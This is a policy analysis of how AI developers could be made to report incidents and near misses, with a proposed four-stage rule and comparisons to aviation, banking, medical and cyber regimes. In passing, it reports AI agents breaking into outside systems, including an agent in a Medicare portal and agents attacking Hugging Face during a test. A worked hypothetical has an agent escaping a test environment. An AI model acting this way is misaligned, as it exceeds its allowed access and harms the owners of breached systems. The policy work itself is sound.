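An AI developer can also withhold information more easily than a company reporting its turnover, because the developer is the first to judge whether an agent's behaviour was deception or a harmless error. If reporting an incident will put the developer's name in the news, it has a reason to call the behaviour a harmless error, or to search less thoroughly for incidents.

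Publishing each company's count would make this worse. A may have found nine incidents because it monitors its agents closely, while E may have found none because it barely monitors its own. A customer comparing the counts would prefer E, and A would learn that careful monitoring loses it customers. Adjusting the counts for how long each company's agents ran would not correct for differences in monitoring.

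The argument for naming the developer is strongest when an incident has harmed someone outside the company. The victim usually knows that something happened, so the developer is less able to hide it, and other customers may need to protect themselves. The argument is weakest for near misses that only the developer's own monitors could have caught, because the agency depends on the developer's willingness to look for them. An agency could name the company when outsiders are harmed and publish only totals and technical lessons for these near misses. Developers would then have an incentive to describe harmful incidents as near misses, so the agency would also need to accept reports from victims and compare them with the developers' accounts.

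## Deadlines, corrections and liability protection for AI developers

The rules below give a company between an hour and 30 days to make its first report. Most then require corrections, but few protect the company from the consequences of what it reports.

| Rule | First report | Updates | Errors in a report | Liability protection | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US gas prices (FERC) | Voluntary, daily or monthly | Corrections through the index publisher | Presumed honest if the company follows five standards | No penalty or referral for inadvertent errors | Manipulation and deliberate falsehood |
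| European power plant outages | Within an hour, under official guidance | A new version when the forecast changes | Reasonable forecasts excused, wrong facts not | None | Public notice can sometimes wait, but notice to the regulator cannot |
| EU aviation | 72 hours for staff, then 72 hours for the employer | First results in 30 days, final ones in about three months | No safe harbour | Staff protected from discipline and administrative cases | Wilful misconduct, gross disregard of risk, national criminal law |
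| US medical devices | 30 days, or five working days if urgent | Within 30 days of new information | Company must explain gaps | Report is not an admission | Facts in the report may still help a plaintiff |
| US automated vehicles | Five days for serious crashes | By the 15th of the next month | Fines for incomplete or untruthful reports | None | None |
| US cyberattacks (not yet in force) | 72 hours | Promptly | No fine for an honest mistake | Report inadmissible; no enforcement based solely on it | Facts obtained elsewhere, answers to a subpoena |
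| State AI laws | 72 hours, or 15 days in California | Optional | Reasonable good-faith statements excused in California and Illinois | None | None |

All of these rules, except those for gas prices, where there is little to investigate, let a company report before it understands what went wrong. None of them excuses a deliberate lie. The state AI laws leave corrections optional, but every other rule makes some kind of follow-up a duty or, for gas traders, a condition of protection.

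### Who needs the report, and how soon

The reporting deadline mostly depends on who has to act on the report. Electricity traders act on an outage within minutes, so the owner of the affected facility has an hour to report it. After a cyberattack, other companies need to block the same attackers within days. The FDA mostly looks for trends across thousands of device reports, so manufacturers have a month to report, but only five working days when somebody has to act to prevent serious harm.

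The protection given to those who report incidents tends to depend on whether the authority could find out another way. NHTSA offers carmakers none and may not need to, because a serious crash usually leaves a damaged car, an injured person and a police record. A pilot's mishearing of an instruction may leave no trace, and aviation law gives pilots strong protection for reporting such errors. Medical devices fit this pattern less well, because the manufacturer often has the fullest record of a failure but gets little protection for reporting it. Many device reports arrive late, though this doesn't prove that more protection would make them punctual.

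An AI incident can spread as fast as a cyberattack and be as hard for outsiders to see as a pilot's mistake. Services Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had been inside its Medicare portal only when the company told it. A single report with a single deadline would come too late for some recipients or too early for others. The owner of a hacked server needs to hear within hours, even if nobody can yet explain the attack. Other developers with the same weakness need a technical warning within days. A regulator trying to establish the cause needs logs and interviews, and can wait weeks for a good account.

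### Which near misses should be compulsory?

A deadline only helps if the event must be reported. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI policy research organisation, recommends making near misses reportable, along with incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It points out that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies their agents had breached, rather than through the reporting laws already in force.

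The Frontier Model Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary information sharing. It distinguishes this from incident reporting, in which a company must notify an authority after a specific event. Sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and depends on trust. The Forum warns that companies will share less if doing so can trigger a duty to report, and that a broad duty would make serious incidents hard to spot among trivial ones.

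The worry about volume is reasonable. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. At that rate, ten harmful AI incidents a year would come with as many as 3,000 near misses, more than an agency with a small staff could investigate. But the Forum's own channel would not substitute for reporting to a regulator. It began as an exchange among six companies, and in May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments, so a near miss that OpenAI reported only there would reach the five other companies but no regulator.

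A law could cover serious near misses without covering every blocked attempt. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it as the agency reviews reports. The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's four kinds of critical safety incident but drops the requirement of death or injury from two of them, so a theft of model weights would count even if nobody was hurt. The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the bill also sets a 72-hour deadline, compared with 15 days in an earlier bill.

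The Hugging Face attack might qualify under the FRONTIER Act as a "loss of control", but the bill's list of definitions does not include that phrase. Vague terms give companies room to avoid reporting. According to Wei and Heim, when NHTSA's rules on defect documents were unclear, carmakers denied that defects existed or that the problems concerned safety. One later recalled cars for the same problems NHTSA had identified. A trigger such as "an agent reached a computer outside its test environment" would leave less to argue about.

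Lesser flaws could go to a voluntary programme. The House Science Committee's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would have NIST, the federal standards agency, run one and keep a national database. *The California Report* suggests, less convincingly, that a developer might earn an exemption from mandatory reporting by testing its model enough before release and publishing a summary. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so such an exemption could leave out some of the incidents a regulator most needs to see.

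GovAI also wants the law to specify what data developers must preserve and to require more reliable ways of attributing actions to agents. These duties matter as much as the deadline because, if a company has deleted the logs and messages from the first days of an incident, nobody can tell whether errors in its first report were honest mistakes.

### What a safe harbour for developers might cover

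*The California Report* cites evidence of low compliance even when reporting is compulsory, for example with bad reactions to vaccines. It suggests that reporting works better when companies and regulators both want to deal with the risk, or when the law adds a safe harbour or another incentive.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer worried about commercial secrets, reputation and lawsuits may also fear being the only company to admit problems. A reporting duty that applies to every developer largely removes that fear. The paper also warns that some developers may test less rigorously if they must disclose the results of safety tests.

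Kolt and colleagues propose protecting commercial secrets through differential disclosure, giving each recipient only the information it needs. An incident report to other developers would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. Government bodies could receive those details, though a report on a dangerous capability might go only to some of them. Only developers that contribute information would receive any from the others. Reports to rivals could also omit the company's name, although Kolt and colleagues accept that readers may infer it from the tests described.

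To reduce the fear of lawsuits, Kolt and colleagues propose a safe harbour from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting system. This seems to mean the safe harbour would protect a company from liability for reporting that an agent broke into somebody's server, but not for letting it happen. They also propose penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Kolt did this work at Google DeepMind, which employed two of the co-authors and would benefit from the safe harbour. The other authors came from universities and research institutes.

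*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a more generous arrangement. A company that finds its own violations through systematic audits, discloses them promptly and corrects them could receive a lower penalty or even immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. This would forgive some of the conduct itself, which makes sense when a missing safeguard has hurt nobody but is much harder to justify once an outsider has suffered a loss.

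GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. A pilot is sensible because nobody knows how much protection developers would need to report more candidly.

### Two models from banking and hospitals

US banks must report transactions they suspect involve crime, generally within 30 days of detecting the relevant facts. Federal law shields them from liability to their customers for filing these suspicious activity reports, and forbids them to tell the customer about a report. Courts have disagreed about whether a bank must have acted in good faith to be protected. The protection is very broad, but it covers what a bank reports about others, so a bank that neglected its own controls against money laundering can still face heavy penalties.

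Copying this immunity for AI developers would therefore protect them when they report a user who tried to build a weapon with their model, but it would do little for a developer reporting its own failure. It could also encourage too many reports. Because banks are protected when they file and risk penalties when they don't, they have good reason to report anything doubtful, and officials receive millions of reports a year.

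The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 comes closer to what a developer might want. A hospital can send its analysis of a medical error to a specialised patient safety organisation, and federal law keeps that analysis out of most lawsuits and disciplinary cases. This privilege does not cover the patient's medical records, so an injured patient can still sue on the basis of what happened. It also generally does not cover reports that a state requires the hospital to file. AI developers could likewise have a protected place to analyse mistakes and a separate duty to account for them with less protection, if the law made sure that a fact did not become secret merely because the company had put it in the protected analysis.

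### A rule in four stages

A reporting rule for AI developers could combine the more useful features of these systems:

1. Short notice. Within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident or serious near miss has happened, the developer tells the authority which systems are affected and whether the danger continues. It marks each statement as confirmed, suspected or unknown. It also warns the owners of affected systems and stops deleting relevant records.
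2. Fuller report. By day 15, the developer supplies a timeline, the instructions its agents were following, what staff knew and when, and the steps it has taken to contain the incident.
3. Correction. Within 72 hours of learning that an earlier report was materially wrong or incomplete, the developer corrects it and explains how it found out. The authority keeps every version.
4. Closing report. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, the developer explains the cause and lists its repairs. An independent investigator checks the account of the most serious cases.

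The authority would presume an error was honest if the developer filed on time, asked the people handling the incident what they knew, and corrected the error on time. The presumption would fail if anybody managing the response had known the statement was wrong. Nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty or to prove a deliberate falsehood. Evidence from any other source would stay usable, even if investigators found it through the report. The rule would not affect anyone's claim for harm.

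The first notice does not ask for a cause, so it avoids the Frontier Model Forum's objection to deadlines that assume the analysis is finished. But a developer could evade disclosure by reporting that an agent had reached one outside computer and marking everything else "unknown". To discourage this, the authority could treat "unknown" as a false statement if anyone managing the response knew the answer. The developer would also have to fill the gaps by day 15, and the authority could ask questions before then.

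A state could enact most of these duties, but it could not prevent a federal agency from using a report, so full protection would require Congress to act. Congress had not passed an AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic's draft bill would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce and override some state laws on incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If Congress overrode New York's reporting section, the state might lose the power to require corrections through rulemaking.

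### One system, then four

Suppose a developer discovers on day 0 that one of its agents has escaped from a test and broken into a customer's system. On day 1, an engineer writes in a staff channel that a second customer's system also looks affected. On day 3, the developer reports one affected system. On day 12, its investigators find that four systems were affected, and the developer corrects the report the same day.

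The report contained two kinds of error. The company reported one system, although the engineer had flagged two systems two days earlier. Nobody at the company had noticed the third and fourth systems before day 12.

| | Good-faith presumption | Use restriction | Full immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third and fourth systems, unnoticed until day 12 | No penalty for the error | Report cannot be evidence in a lawsuit | No penalty |
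| Second system, if managers never saw the message | Protected only if the company made reasonable checks | Message can be evidence | No penalty |
| Second system, if a manager saw the message and left it out | Protection lost | Message can be evidence; the authority can enforce the reporting duty | No penalty, unless the law excludes bad faith |
| Claim by the second system's owner | Can go ahead | Can go ahead, without the report | Blocked |

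A good-faith presumption deals easily with the third and fourth systems. For the second, the authority would need to know who had read the engineer's message. If the manager in charge had read it and left it out to make the incident look smaller, the developer should lose its protection. If the manager had sincerely thought it was a false alarm, the report should still have listed one confirmed system and one suspected system. The authority might treat the omission as an honest misjudgement, but the form would have made it easy to avoid.

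If no manager had read the message, the outcome would depend on how the company had checked for affected systems. It would have a good case if it had asked every engineer on the incident and this one hadn't replied, but not if it had asked nobody. But the presumption puts the burden of proof on the authority, which may not know that the message exists. If the staff channel automatically deleted messages after a week, the engineer's warning would be gone by day 8. The liability protection therefore has to come with the duty to stop deleting records.

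A use restriction, by contrast, applies whether or not the error was honest. The second customer could not show a jury the report from day 3 or the correction from day 12. The customer could still obtain the engineer's message, which was not written for the authority, and use it to argue that an earlier warning would have prevented some of its losses.

Critics may worry that a developer would put everything damaging into a protected report so that nobody could use it. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Incident Reporting Act preserves liability that others can establish from information "obtained independently of the report". Under that wording, if a prosecutor read the correction and then subpoenaed the server logs, the developer could argue that the logs were not obtained independently because the report had led the prosecutor to them. The four-stage rule rules out that argument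 by keeping existing evidence usable. This also means that a frank report may still help investigators, so some developers will remain cautious.

Another weakness of the bill is that it keeps reports out of criminal cases, except to enforce the bill's own requirements. Prosecutors charged Cruise under a general law against false records, and a similar charge against an AI developer might fail if the false report itself were inadmissible. The Secretary of Commerce would still have strong powers, such as inspecting records, taking sworn testimony and ordering a developer to produce what it had left out.

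Full immunity would make the engineer's message almost irrelevant. If the agent had copied the second customer's files on day 5, and a warning on day 3 could have prevented this, the customer would still have no claim against the developer. The developer would also have little reason to count the affected systems carefully, because a poor report would protect it as well as a good one.

Congress has considered bills that take opposite approaches to liability. The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits* describes a proposal by Senator Cynthia Lummis to protect developers from liability for their software's mistakes if they disclose how it works. Reckless developers would get no protection, and her office denied that the bill created blanket immunity. A bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley would let individuals and attorneys general sue over defective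 AI products, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. A reporting rule can avoid this dispute by protecting incident reports without shielding the harmful conduct they describe.

That also preserves most of the deterrence. In the study of data breach laws that Wei and Heim cite, consumer complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole for stolen encrypted data. Companies could no longer keep such breaches quiet and may have taken more care. The finding does not show whether they feared penalties or publicity, but it is a reason not to let a developer avoid both by filing a report.

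### Does protection bring in better reports?

The evidence that protection improves reporting is weak. NASA's protected reporting system for aviation has received more than two million reports, and Wei and Heim attribute its success partly to the limits on enforcement. But only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined a similar programme that NASA ran for the Federal Railroad Administration, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Protection from punishment evidently did not convince them that reporting was worthwhile.

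Both those programmes are voluntary, so the number of reports or participants is a fair measure of their success. A mandatory system for AI succeeds if developers report sooner and leave out less.

A pilot could test this on near misses, where no victim would lose a claim. Wei and Heim find broad agreement that companies should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. The authority could offer protection for two years and record three things about each case: how long the developer took to report after its first internal alert, whether it made corrections before anyone asked, and which facts independent investigators later found in the preserved logs but not in the report. With only a few developers, there would be too little data for firm statistics, and companies might behave better than usual while they knew that investigators were checking. But officials could study each case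 closely. If developers kept leaving out what their engineers had already flagged, the protection could expire after the two years.
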